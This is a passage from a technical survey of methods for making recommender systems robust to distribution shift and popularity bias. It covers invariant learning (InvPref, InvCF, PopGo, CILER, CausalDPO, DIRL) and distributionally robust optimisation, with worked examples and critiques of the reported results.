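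The two losses differ, so V-REx penalises this model. Chen and colleagues prove that adding V-REx to IRMv1 leaves only the truly invariant predictors for this whole family of two-signal problems. They cite *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) as showing that IRMv1 can fail this way even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data. The penalty is also hard to tune because its gradient often conflicts with that of the ordinary loss. A small λ changes little, and a large one can stop the model from learning useful patterns.

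### Clicks that depend on the environment

Invariant learning usually assumes that the stable relations are enough to predict the outcome, apart from random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reformulating CTR Prediction*, argue that clicks violate this sufficiency condition. They distinguish relations of three types:

- Gender and product category predict clicks in the same way all year.
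- Stock and category really do affect clicks during a lockdown, when people look for whatever is available, and stop mattering afterwards.
- Price and colour predict clicks only because good products tend to be both expensive and attractive, and the pattern weakens once counterfeits appear.

A model limited to the stable relations cannot fit the lockdown clicks, but standard invariant training would still push it to fit them. Zhang and colleagues propose Disentangled Invariant Learning, which cuts the log into consecutive periods and treats each as an environment. Every feature has one shared vector and a separate vector for each period. The method trains the period vectors to fit their own period, then holds them fixed while it trains the shared vectors on all periods, with the V-REx penalty and extra weight on the periods with the highest loss. The shared vectors do not need to fit the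 lockdown's effects because the period vectors already account for them.

### Splitting a log that has no labels

Dates and regions are natural choices of environment, but they help only if the unstable relation differs between them. If popularity predicts clicks equally well in every month of the log, comparing months cannot reveal that the relation is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same point about random splits, whose parts all follow one distribution. For linear models, they prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are diverse enough. The theorem requires more environments as the number of input features grows, although two were enough in their experiments.

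They also warn that splitting on an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance that the method is looking for. In the running example, taste is correct 75% of the time and popularity 85% in the pooled training data. Two possible splits lead to opposite conclusions:

| How the log is split | Taste correct in each part | Popularity correct in each part | Signal that looks stable |
|---|---|---|---|
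| By whether popularity was correct | 75% and 75% | 100% and 0% | Taste |
| By whether taste was correct | 100% and 0% | 85% and 85% | Popularity |

An invariant method trained on the second split would ignore users' tastes and rely on item popularity, and its low penalty would indicate that it had succeeded. An algorithm that creates its own environments could produce either split or a mixture of the two.

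### InvPref

InvPref, which Wang, He and others proposed in 2022, infers the environments while it trains. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Debiasing Learning for Recommendation via Biased Imputation*, restate the procedure:

1. Every user and every item has an invariant vector and a variant vector. Every environment has a vector of its own. The designer chooses the number of environments.
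2. For each pair, the method multiplies the two invariant vectors position by position to get the invariant preference. It multiplies the two variant vectors and the environment vector in the same way to get the variant preference. Adding up the positions of each product and applying σ turns it into a probability.
3. The two probabilities, multiplied together, predict the logged outcome. The method tries this with each environment vector in turn and assigns the interaction to the environment with the lowest loss.
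4. A small classifier learns to predict the assigned environment from the invariant preference. Training adjusts the invariant vectors in the opposite direction, so that the classifier fails.
5. When the model ranks items, it uses the invariant probability alone.

The combined loss is

L_inv − α · L_env + β · L_var

where L_inv is the loss of the invariant probability on the logged outcomes, L_env is the classifier's loss, and L_var is the loss of the product from step 3. The minus sign makes the invariant vectors work against the classifier, whose own parameters minimise L_env. For their own method, which builds on InvPref, Bai and colleagues used two environments, α = 1.9 and β = 9.9.

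Suppose a user-item pair has an invariant probability of 0.8 and a variant probability of 0.9 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2. The products are 0.72 and 0.24. If the user clicked, the losses are 0.33 and 1.43, so the interaction is assigned to environment 1. If the user did not click, the losses are 1.27 and 0.27, so it is assigned to environment 2.

A click is therefore always assigned to the environment with the higher variant score for that pair, and a missing click to the one with the lower score. If one environment has the higher score for most pairs, the environment label nearly reveals whether the user clicked. Training the invariant vectors to predict clicks then conflicts with keeping that label out of them.

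IRM requires a given taste score to imply the same chance of a click in every environment, whereas InvPref's classifier pushes the taste scores themselves towards the same distribution in every environment. If people with a stable taste for documentaries watch mostly at weekends, taste scores will differ between weekdays and weekends. If the inferred environments follow that division, training will remove some of this stable taste from the scores. The IRM and V-REx papers both criticise distribution-matching methods for this reason.

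### What InvPref leaves out

Bai and colleagues compared InvPref with matrix factorisation on the random test items of Yahoo!R3 and Coat. InvPref's NDCG@5 was 9.5% higher on Yahoo!R3 (0.6578 against 0.6007) but only 2.7% higher on Coat (0.4241 against 0.4128). Recall@5 on Coat was almost the same (0.4721 against 0.4716). Over 20 runs on Yahoo!R3 that differed only in their random seed, InvPref's accuracy also varied more than that of matrix factorisation. All of these methods still relied on some unbiased data, since Bai and colleagues chose the settings on a small sample of the random ratings.

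They attribute both weaknesses to the variant preference, which InvPref learns and then discards. For some test pairs, the variant probability was closer to the user's true response than the invariant one. Their own method, KD-Debias, therefore blends the two. If d is the gap between the invariant and variant probabilities, the blend is

weight on the invariant probability = (1 − d)^γ, and the rest on the variant probability

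with γ = 0.17. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the gap is 0.5, the weights are 0.89 and 0.11, and the blend is 0.74. The variant part counts for more as the gap grows, on the reasoning that a large gap means the user's current needs have moved away from her long-term taste. That may be true of a user who is planning a holiday, but a large gap could equally come from heavy exposure, and the formula treats the two cases alike.

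The method then uses distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. Here the small model is plain matrix factorisation, and its targets are the blended probabilities instead of the logged outcomes. It has half as many parameters as InvPref. NDCG@5 for the variants was:

| Model | Yahoo!R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| InvPref | 0.6578 | 0.4241 |
| Blend, no distillation | 0.6326 | 0.4291 |
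| Invariant probabilities, distilled | 0.6693 | 0.4278 |
| Blend with equal weights, distilled | 0.6596 | 0.4643 |
| Blend, distilled (KD-Debias) | 0.6739 | 0.4687 |

The source of the gain differs between the two datasets. On Yahoo!R3, distilling the invariant probabilities alone gave about 70% of the improvement over InvPref, and the variant information added the rest. Without distillation, the blend did worse than InvPref. On Coat, distilling the invariant probabilities gave less than a tenth of the improvement, and the rest depended on the variant information. Coat has only 290 users, though, so a large effect there is weaker evidence than a similar one on Yahoo!R3.

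Distillation probably helps because probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. A target of 0.74 marks a click as lukewarm rather than enthusiastic, and a small model trained on such targets has less noise to fit. This would also explain why KD-Debias was about as stable across seeds as matrix factorisation.

### CausPref: causal structure among features

He, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CausPref*, avoid environments altogether and look for stability in the features of users and items. They assume covariate shift, with a fixed chance of a click given the features. By Bayes' rule, that chance is approximately

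P(click | user, item) = P(item | user, click) / [ P(item | user, click) + C · P(item | user, no click) ]

where C is the number of missing clicks per click. The log does not record what users dislike. He and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that the distribution of items a user clicks on is also stable and determines the distribution of items she does not want.

CausPref learns the distribution of clicked items by fitting a causal graph over the features. The graph has no loops, and arrows between user and item features run only from user to item, since a user's age may influence the genre she picks but not the reverse. It then uses the learned preference to choose negative training examples that the user is unlikely to want, instead of picking unclicked items at random. Because the model uses features instead of IDs, it can also score new users and items.

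The second assumption fails under exposure shift. For the user who clicks on 30% of the documentaries and 10% of the comedies she sees, documentaries make up 75% of her clicks if the service shows her equal numbers of each, and 92% if it shows her four times as many documentaries as comedies. Her taste is the same, but the distribution that CausPref treats as stable has changed. The method therefore suits shifts in who the users are, such as a launch in a new city, better than shifts in what the service shows them.

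### What it takes to identify the stable part

InvPref's variation across seeds raises the question of whether a log contains enough information to separate the two kinds of preference at all. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that without further restrictions it does not. Suppose a user's score for an item is

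score = stable part + 2 × sensitive part

with a stable part of 2 and a sensitive part of 1 during holidays and 0 otherwise. The scores are 4 and 2. Now define a new "stable" part as the sum of the old two, which is 3 during holidays and 2 otherwise, and keep the sensitive part as it was. The formula

score = new stable part + sensitive part

gives 4 and 2 again. Both models predict exactly the same clicks, so no amount of data can choose between them, yet the "stable" part of the second model changes with the holidays. If the log recorded holidays, a penalty could rule the second model out. When the method has to infer the environment too, its starting values and penalties decide the split.

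Wang and colleagues remove this ambiguity in their own method, CILER, by restricting the model. They treat the environment as a hidden variable and prove that the sensitive part is identifiable, up to reordering its components and rescaling each one, under these conditions:

- The environment's distribution depends on observed user features, and the designer knows which family it belongs to, such as the Gaussian.
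- The user features vary enough. A Gaussian environment with k components needs at least 2k + 1 sufficiently different feature values.
- The environment changes preference through a polynomial, and the designer has set its degree and the order of its variables correctly.
- Different hidden preferences always produce different item scores, and the clicks are enough to recover those scores.

Applying the model elsewhere also requires assuming that only the mix of user features changes, and that it stays within the range the training data covered. If people with the same features start to want different things, the guarantee no longer applies.

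An operator cannot check most of these conditions on a real log, so Wang and colleagues tested them on artificial data where the true components were known. The recovered components had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ones when the features varied enough, and 0.55 when they did not. Recovery was far from complete even when the features varied enough, and it became worse as the number of components grew.

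Unlike InvPref, CILER keeps the sensitive part when it ranks items. It draws several environments from the distribution that fits the user's features and averages the predictions, in the same spirit as backdoor adjustment. On Meituan's weekday-to-weekend test, Recall@50 was 0.0503 with averaging and 0.0336 with a single environment. The main comparison, which omits InvPref, gave these values of Recall@50 on shifted data:

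| Method | Meituan (weekday to weekend) | Yelp (between regions) |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation machine | 0.0121 | 0.0964 |
| CausPref | 0.0344 | 0.1346 |
| DT3OR (updates the model at test time) | 0.0415 | 0.1441 |
| CILER | 0.0503 | 0.1486 |

CILER beats the best competitor by 21% on Meituan and 3% on Yelp. Robustness to the shift explains only part of its lead over the factorisation machine, a standard model that scores pairs of features, because CILER also scored higher on unshifted Meituan data (0.1147 against 0.0846). The Meituan result also provides little evidence of how CILER handles popularity shift, which is negligible in that dataset.

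Some of CILER's gains come from a gate, a set of learned weights on the hidden preferences, which plays no role in the identifiability proof. On the artificial dataset, removing the gate lowered Recall@20 from 0.1626 to 0.1432, while removing either of the two restrictions that give identifiability lowered it only to about 0.153. On Yelp, the restrictions mattered more than the gate.

### CausalDPO: invariance for language-model recommenders

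Some generative recommenders are large language models that read a user's history and write the name of the next item. Developers often finish their training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses triples of a history x, a chosen item y₊ and a rejected item y₋:

DPO loss = −ln σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here r(x, y) is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability of writing y and that of a frozen earlier copy. The DPO loss has the same form as the BPR loss, with r in place of the inner product, and it raises the same concern about popularity. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* shows that if a feature of the environment is more common among chosen items than among rejected ones, DPO keeps increasing the weight on that feature. After DPO training, the models recommended the most popular groups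 of items more often than before and the least popular groups less often.

The paper's remedy, CausalDPO, infers environments from the model's internal representations. For each batch of examples, it compresses these representations and groups them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions and so needs no preset number of clusters. Each example then belongs to every cluster to some degree, depending on its distance from the centres. An example at distance 1 from one centre and 2 from another belongs 73% to the nearer one. The training objective is

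DPO loss + λ · (difference between the clusters in the distribution of the model's outputs for chosen items)

The penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy between the output distributions of different environments, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. It resembles the classifier in InvPref more than IRM, since it makes outputs alike across environments rather than making their relation to clicks alike. If one cluster consists of users with strong and predictable tastes, the penalty also reduces the legitimate difference between that cluster and the others.

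When plotted, the clusters on Yelp2018 lined up with item popularity and those on MovieLens-10M with time periods, in each case the factor that had shifted in the test. This is some evidence that the clusters reflect real conditions, but the plots do not show how much the clusters also divide users' tastes.

CausalDPO's average lead over the strongest competitor on each of four accuracy measures was 22% under popularity shift on Yelp2018, 16% under temporal shift on MovieLens-10M and 13% under exposure shift on Book-Crossing. The paper's text reports 24% for MovieLens-10M, but the scores in its table give 16%. Each pass over the Book-Crossing data took 20% longer with CausalDPO than with DPO.

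The absolute scores are very low. On Yelp2018, CausalDPO ranked the correct item in its top 20 for 1.79% of test cases, compared with 1.64% for the best other language-model method and 1.51% for SASRec, a much smaller model that reads sequences of item IDs.

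## Separating popularity from preference in the representations

InvPref and CILER have to infer what varies between environments, and a wrong inference can make them discard information about users' tastes. Popularity is easier to handle because it can be counted from the click log. InvCF and PopGo, both from 2023, train a separate popularity model and then rank items without it. They differ in how they keep popularity out of the remaining vectors.

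### InvCF: two encoders and two conditions

InvCF, the invariant collaborative filtering method from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, trains two encoders with the same architecture, either matrix factorisation or LightGCN. The preference encoder takes user and item IDs. The popularity encoder takes only their interaction counts and treats each count as a category, so all items with 37 clicks share one popularity vector. Concatenating the preference and popularity vectors gives the full representation of a user or item.

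The method aims for two conditions:

- Invariance: once the preference vectors are known, popularity adds nothing to the prediction of a click.
- Independence: popularity vectors carry no information about preference vectors, and the reverse.

The invariance condition alone would not separate popularity from preference. An item vector from ordinary matrix factorisation already encodes the item's popularity, so adding the click count would hardly improve the prediction. Such a vector therefore nearly meets the invariance condition, and the independence condition is meant to exclude it.

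### When quality drives popularity

The two conditions conflict if items become popular because they are good. Suppose two documentaries fit a user's taste equally well, but people like her enjoy the good one 60% of the time and the poor one 30%. If good films in this catalogue are always popular and poor ones never are, a preference vector that is independent of popularity cannot carry information about quality. The model then predicts 45% for both films and may recommend the poor one, even though she is more likely to enjoy the good one.

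| | Invariance | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors include quality | Holds | Fails |
| Preference vectors leave quality out | Fails, because popularity now indicates quality | Holds |

The link between ratings and popularity that Zhao, Chen and colleagues measured varied between datasets, so the size of the conflict probably varies too. InvCF is also meant to make each user's preference vector independent of the user's number of interactions, which creates a similar problem. Someone who has watched 2,000 films probably has different tastes from someone who has watched 20, and removing the link between activity and taste would remove real preference.

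Conformity breaks the invariance condition in another way. When people conform, popularity directly affects what they click, so clicks still depend on popularity however well a representation captures people's taste.

### How InvCF trains

The loss has four parts:

InvCF loss = preference loss + α · popularity loss + λ₁ · swapping loss + λ₂ · dependence penalty

The preference loss is a softmax loss on the preference vectors alone, and the popularity loss is the same loss on the popularity vectors alone. They train each encoder to predict clicks from its own input.

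The swapping loss is meant to produce invariance. For each click, InvCF replaces the user's popularity vector with that of a randomly chosen user and computes the softmax loss on the joined vectors. It then does the same with the item's popularity vector. A documentary with 40 clicks may receive the popularity vector of a blockbuster, and the model is still trained to rank it above items the user did not click. The source of the replacement had little effect on the Tencent video data. Drawing it only from popular items, only from unpopular ones, or only from a different popularity group changed NDCG@20 by no more than about 3%.

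The dependence penalty is meant to produce independence. It is the distance correlation between preference and popularity vectors, computed once over users and once over items. For two items k and l, let a_kl be the distance between their preference vectors and b_kl the distance between their popularity vectors. Each table of distances is then centred:

A_kl = a_kl − (mean of row k) − (mean of column l) + (mean of the whole table)

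B_kl follows from b_kl in the same way. The distance correlation, dCor, compares the two tables:

dCor² = Σ A_kl · B_kl / √( Σ A_kl² · Σ B_kl² )

Distance correlation ranges from 0 to 1 and, given enough items, is zero only if the two sets of vectors are independent. Ordinary correlation detects only straight-line relations. For example, if three items have preference values −1, 0 and 1 and popularity values 1, 0 and 1, popularity is the square of preference, yet their ordinary correlation is zero. Their distance correlation is 0.56. In small samples, though, even unrelated vectors have a distance correlation above zero.

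InvCF ranks items with the preference vectors alone, so it needs no more computation at inference than its backbone. Training takes longer, at 738 seconds with LightGCN on Yahoo!R3, compared with 232 for LightGCN alone.

The dependence penalty is the only part that consistently pushes popularity out of the preference vectors. When an item is given another item's popularity vector, only its preference vector can account for how often people clicked on it, so the swapping loss is lower if the preference vector encodes popularity. Swapping the user's popularity vector does less harm, because the item's own popularity vector can still account for its clicks. But the preference loss, which always has a weight of 1, also requires the preference vectors to explain the whole log without the popularity vectors.

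### Where InvCF's gain comes from

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed one module at a time with matrix factorisation on Yahoo!R3, whose test items are random:

| Model | Recall@20 | NDCG@20 | Training epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, as the baseline | 0.1063 | 0.0476 | not given |
| Softmax loss only | 0.1470 | 0.0688 | 264.5 |
| Dependence penalty, no swapping | 0.1457 | 0.0701 | 304.8 |
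| Swapping, no dependence penalty | 0.1464 | 0.0696 | 419.1 |
| InvCF | 0.1566 | 0.0732 | 164.2 |

About four fifths of the gain in recall (0.0407 of 0.0503) appears before either module is added. The likely reason is a change of loss, but this is an inference, because Zhang, Zheng and colleagues do not name the baseline's loss. Matrix factorisation used BPR in the PopGo study, which shares four authors with this one. However, the settings they searched for the InvCF baseline include at least 128 negative examples per click, which suggests a softmax loss. If the baseline did use softmax, this part of the gain came from some other difference in training that was also unrelated to invariance.

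Neither module raises recall on its own. Together they raise it by 6.5% and also shorten training. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on each other, which fits the argument that invariance is too easy to satisfy without independence. But the weights they chose make this explanation doubtful:

| Dataset | λ₁ (swapping), matrix factorisation | λ₂ (penalty), matrix factorisation | λ₁ (swapping), LightGCN | λ₂ (penalty), LightGCN |
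|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Coat | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 0 |
| Douban Movie | 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| Meituan | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0 |
| Tencent | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |

The dependence penalty has a weight of zero in three of the ten configurations and at most one millionth in three more. Since the penalty cannot exceed 2, it has practically no effect in those six. Only LightGCN on Douban Movie gives both modules a weight above 0.001. In the ablation on Yahoo!R3, the swapping loss has a weight of 0.00001, so it directly affects the preference vectors far less than the preference loss does. It could still affect them indirectly by changing the popularity vectors, whose own loss has a weight of only 0.0001, but the ablation does not test this.

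The choice of penalty matters more than the ablation suggests. On Tencent, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues replaced distance correlation with two alternatives and measured NDCG@20 on three test sets, each with a flatter spread of clicks than the last, and on validation data as skewed as the training data:

| Penalty | Mild shift | Moderate shift | Strong shift | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.0342 | 0.0221 | 0.0165 | 0.0748 |
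| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.0355 | 0.0241 | 0.0182 | 0.0475 |
| L2 | 0.0279 | 0.0178 | 0.0135 | 0.0863 |

MMD raised accuracy under the strongest shift by 10% and lowered it on validation data by 36%. L2 did the reverse. An operator who picked the penalty with the best validation score would choose the one that did worst on every shifted test. The weight for distance correlation in this configuration is 10⁻⁸, so the first row is close to a model with no penalty. The MMD row is probably a better guide to the effect of a substantial penalty, and it shows the trade-off for which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues criticise earlier debiasing methods.

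MMD is also an odd choice for this purpose, because two sets of vectors can have the same distribution without being independent. If every item's preference vector were an exact copy of its popularity vector, the MMD between the two sets would be zero.

Other groups' results for InvCF conflict. It beat LightGCN on Douban and Amazon-Book in *Large Language Model Enhanced Graph Invariant Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2025), but scored below plain matrix factorisation on all three datasets in the 2026 runs by Wang and colleagues. Replications should include the softmax-only model, which is easy to run because the released code, *InvCF*, has separate switches for the softmax loss and the distance correlation. The code's lambda1, lambda2 and lambda3 are the paper's α, λ₂ and λ₁, so copying the published values in order would swap the weights of the two modules.

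### PopGo: learning the shortcut first

PopGo, the method that Zhang, Ma and colleagues proposed, does not try to make two sets of vectors independent. It first trains a model to predict clicks from popularity alone, then uses that model's predictions to discount what popularity already explains. Training has two stages:

1. A shortcut model with the same architecture as the backbone receives only the interaction counts of the user and the item. It trains for five epochs with the softmax loss and is then frozen. For each pair it gives a number b(u, i) between 0 and 1, which is high if the counts alone suggest a click.
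2. The main model trains with the softmax loss on s(u, i) · b(u, i) instead of its own score s(u, i).

The main model's score alone ranks the items. The shortcut model is small because users or items with equal counts share a vector. On Yelp2018, it has 865 vectors, while the main model has 69,736.

Suppose that a hit has b = 0.9 and a niche film has b = 0.3, that the main model scores both at 0.5, and that the temperature is 0.07, the value Zhang, Ma and colleagues used on every dataset. With one unclicked item in the comparison, the losses are:

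| Clicked | Not clicked | Masked scores | PopGo loss | Plain softmax loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Niche film | 0.45 and 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.69 |
| Niche film | Hit | 0.15 and 0.45 | 4.30 | 0.69 |

A click on the hit barely changes the main model because popularity already predicts it, while a click on the niche film produces a large loss until the main model scores the film about three times as high as the hit. PD discounts popularity in much the same way, but PopGo's factor depends on the user's count as well as the item's, so a film's discount can differ between heavy and casual users.

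The discount works this way only while scores are positive. If the hit and the niche film both score −0.5, their masked scores are −0.45 and −0.15, so the hit counts as the less likely click in the loss. This can happen in training because cosine similarities can be negative.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also argue theoretically that PopGo maximises the information a user-item pair provides about a click beyond what popularity provides. Their derivation replaces the exponential of the masked score with the product of the shortcut's probability and the exponential of the main score. That step is valid if the logarithm of the probability is added to the main score, as in Cheng's separate ln p(i) term. PopGo instead multiplies the main score by the probability, so the argument supports a slightly different method from the one they tested.

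### How much the shortcut model adds

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested each model on a sample of clicks spread evenly over items, or nearly so, and on another sample as skewed as the training data. Some column headings in their ablation are misplaced, but its scores can be matched to datasets through the main results. Recall@20 with matrix factorisation was:

| Dataset | Test clicks | BPR loss | Softmax loss, no shortcut model | PopGo |
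|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp2018 | Even | 0.0064 | 0.0081 | 0.0095 |
| Yelp2018 | Skewed | 0.0801 | 0.0891 | 0.1075 |
| Tencent | Even | 0.0047 | 0.0054 | 0.0072 |
| Tencent | Skewed | 0.0874 | 0.1125 | 0.1279 |
| Amazon-Book | Even | 0.0104 | 0.0136 | 0.0162 |
| Amazon-Book | Skewed | 0.0825 | 0.1042 | 0.1081 |
| Alibaba-iFashion | Even | 0.0039 | 0.0047 | 0.0076 |
| Alibaba-iFashion | Skewed | 0.0603 | 0.0761 | 0.1050 |

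Switching from BPR to softmax accounts for 22% to 85% of the total gain, and a little under half on average. The shortcut model therefore adds more here than InvCF's two modules did on Yahoo!R3. PopGo also improves accuracy on skewed tests, where frequency weights lowered it.

The gain on skewed tests is surprising, because popularity helps prediction when the test data resemble the log, and PopGo removes it from the final score. Temperature may explain part of the gain. Multiplying a score by b has the same effect on the loss as dividing the temperature by b, so at b = 0.5 a temperature of 0.07 acts like 0.14, which is inside the range that Wu and colleagues found to work. Removing the shortcut model lowers the effective temperature, possibly below the best range. Unless Zhang, Ma and colleagues retuned the temperature for the variant without a shortcut model, some of the gain in the last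 column may come from a better temperature rather than less reliance on popularity.

The LightGCN results are harder to compare because that version of PopGo uses a softmax loss with negatives drawn from the same batch, which already corrects for popularity. On Yelp2018, this loss without the shortcut model raised Recall@20 from 0.0069 to 0.0101 on the even test but lowered it from 0.0938 to 0.0800 on the skewed test. Adding the shortcut model raised Recall@20 to 0.0151 on the even test and 0.1037 on the skewed test.

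### Are the vectors really separate?

Both studies rely partly on pictures to show that the vectors no longer mix popularity with preference. For InvCF, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained small models with three-dimensional vectors on a tenth of the Yelp2018 interactions and plotted the vectors on a sphere. The angles between preference and popularity vectors were more concentrated for InvCF than for the softmax loss. Variants of InvCF with only one of its modules barely differed from the softmax loss.

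Zhang, Ma and colleagues plotted PopGo's item vectors in two dimensions and found a clearer boundary between popular and unpopular items than with plain matrix factorisation. They take this as a sign of good representations. But if popular and unpopular items form separate groups, one can infer an item's popularity from its vector, which the method is meant to prevent.

*Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* (Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) criticises the field's habit of judging separation by eye. They measured how cleanly the positions in user vectors match known interests, such as groups of film tags, for five recommenders on four datasets. More separation made the vectors easier to interpret but had no consistent link with accuracy. One model's separation score on MovieLens-1M was 0.19, compared with 0.75 in an earlier paper.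 The models separate interests from one another, not popularity from preference, and the random test splits contain no popularity shift. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about InvCF and PopGo, but it gives good reason to measure separation instead of judging it from plots.

A simple test for popularity in the preference vectors is to train a small model to predict items' click counts from them. If its predictions are accurate on held-out items, the vectors still encode popularity. Some of that information may reflect what users prefer, but only their responses to randomly shown items can show whether it does.

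### DIRL: invariance can destroy useful differences

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminative-Invariant Representation Learning for Unbiased Recommendation*, show that making representations invariant can cost accuracy even without a conflict over quality. They study ratings, where the log records both likes and dislikes, and compare the logged pairs with pairs under random exposure. Their analysis uses a known bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

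error under random exposure ≤ error on the log + ½ · (difference between the two sets of representations) + joint error + a term that shrinks as data grow

The joint error is the lowest total error a single predictor could reach on the two sets. Invariance methods reduce the difference between the sets and assume that the joint error is small. A model that gave every pair the same vector would remove that difference, but it could not tell likes from dislikes, so its joint error would be large. Pan and colleagues call the ability to tell them apart discriminability and measure it as one minus half the joint error.

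Label shift makes the conflict unavoidable. On Yahoo!R3, 40% of the logged pairs are likes, compared with 8% of the randomly chosen ones. If the representations of the two sets had identical distributions, any predictor would label the same share of pairs as likes in both. Its error rates on the two sets would then add up to at least 40% − 8% = 32%, so discriminability could not exceed 0.84. Label shift alone does little harm to a ranking, but it harms a method that forces the two distributions to match. To check this, Pan and colleagues removed likes from the log until they were as common as in the random data, then aligned the representations using this reduced log. Both discriminability and accuracy rose.

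Their method, DIRL, starts from matrix factorisation and adds three terms to its loss:

- Alignment: a classifier works against the recommender, as in InvPref, but it tries to tell logged pairs from pairs drawn at random from the catalogue. The random pairs need no ratings.
- Clustering: vectors of pairs with the same label move towards their common centre, and the centres for likes and dislikes move apart. For random pairs, the model's own predictions serve as labels.
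- Contrast: the average score of logged pairs should exceed that of random pairs. The term has the same form as the BPR loss, so its pull weakens as the gap grows.

The contrast term keeps the alignment from erasing the real difference in how common likes are. NDCG@5 on randomly exposed data was:

| Model | Yahoo!R3 | KuaiRand-Pure (video) | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.4790 | 0.3271 | 0.5219 |
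| Alignment only | 0.5627 | 0.3508 | 0.5841 |
| Alignment and contrast | 0.6291 | 0.3872 | 0.5956 |
| Alignment and clustering | 0.6510 | 0.3784 | 0.6036 |
| DIRL, all three | 0.6805 | 0.3991 | 0.6101 |
| InvPref | 0.6229 | 0.3678 | 0.5926 |

Alignment alone gave 42% of DIRL's gain on Yahoo!R3, 33% on KuaiRand-Pure and 71% on Coat. Adding the clustering and contrast terms to another alignment method also raised its accuracy on Yahoo!R3, so their benefit does not depend on DIRL's form of alignment. The size of the gains is less certain, because Bai and colleagues measured 0.6007 for matrix factorisation on Yahoo!R3 with the same metric, which is well above the 0.4790 here and also above the result for alignment alone. Differences in data preparation may explain part of the gap, but a weak baseline would also inflate every gain in the Yahoo!R3 column.

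DIRL suits services that collect ratings or record which shown items people ignored. The contrast term relies on prior knowledge that likes are more common in the log than under random exposure, which is usually true when people choose what to rate. In a log of only clicks, every recorded pair has the same label, so the clustering term has no dislikes to separate from the likes. Pan and colleagues leave that case to future work.

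## Distributionally robust training

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the designer decides only how far future data may differ from the log, and training minimises the loss under the worst distribution within that distance. InvCF and PopGo instead assume that popularity is the unstable factor, and InvPref tries to infer from the log what varies.

### The minimax objective

Training becomes a contest between the model, which lowers the loss, and an imagined adversary, who picks the data:

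minimise over models [ maximum over Q of (average loss under Q) ], where D(Q, P₀) ≤ η

P₀ is the central distribution, usually the training data, and D measures distance from it, usually as a KL divergence. The distributions Q that satisfy the condition form the uncertainty set, with radius η. When η = 0, the set contains only P₀, and the objective is ordinary training. As η grows, the adversary can move more weight onto the examples with the highest loss. DRO therefore reweights the log, as inverse propensity scoring does, but its weights depend on the model's current loss on each example, so they change during training.

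If the future distribution lies inside the uncertainty set, its average loss cannot exceed the worst-case training loss, apart from sampling error. A set with a small radius may not include the real shift, but increasing the radius adds distributions that will never occur, and training for them makes the model less accurate. *Temporally and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) describes this over-pessimism as the reason for group DRO, which allows only the proportions of whole groups of examples to change.

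### Group DRO and its streaming version

In group DRO, the designer divides the log into groups, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of them. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Implementations usually soften this rule and weight each group in proportion to e^(κL), where L is the group's loss and κ sets how sharply the weights favour the worst group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which applies the method to language models, proves that the softened objective is

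(1/κ) · ln Σ e^(κL), summed over groups

and that with B groups it differs from the true worst-group loss by at most (ln B)/κ.

The choice of groups determines which shifts the training covers. Grouping users by activity covers a rise in the share of casual users, but not a shift in which everyone stops watching last year's films. Groups can also be based on time periods, regions or clusters of similar users. Many small groups cover more possible shifts, but each has fewer examples, so its loss is harder to estimate.

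Group DRO is unstable in recommenders because most users and items have few interactions. A training batch may hold only a handful of examples from a group, and the exponential weighting magnifies errors in the measured loss. Suppose three groups have true losses of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and each group's weight is proportional to exp(κ × loss), with κ = 10. The weights should be 67%, 24% and 9%. If one batch happens to give the middle group a loss of 0.70, the weights become 26%, 71% and 4%, and that training step emphasizes the wrong group.

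Streaming DRO, which Wen, Yi and others proposed for recommenders in 2022, sets the weights from a running estimate of each group's loss. If the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, the middle group's estimate rises only to 0.52, and the weights are 63%, 28% and 9%. But the running estimate is slower to reflect real changes in a group's loss.

### The softmax loss as a worst case

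The softmax loss already contains a form of DRO. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *BSL*, proved this by starting from a very simple loss for one user:

−(average score of clicked items) + (average score of unclicked items)

They replaced the second average with its worst case, the highest average score that any reweighting of the unclicked items can reach within a KL radius η. Let p_j be the original weight of unclicked item j, s_j its score and q_j the adversary's weight. The derivation has three steps:

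1. The adversary maximises Σ q_j s_j, provided that the weights sum to one and Σ q_j ln(q_j/p_j) is at most η.
2. Charging the adversary a price τ for each unit of divergence turns this into maximising Σ q_j s_j − τ · Σ q_j ln(q_j/p_j). Setting the slope in each q_j to the same constant gives

   q_j = p_j e^(s_j/τ) / Σ_k p_k e^(s_k/τ)

3. It follows that ln(q_j/p_j) = s_j/τ − ln Σ_k p_k e^(s_k/τ). Averaging both sides with the weights q_j, and using the fact that the adversary spends the whole radius, gives

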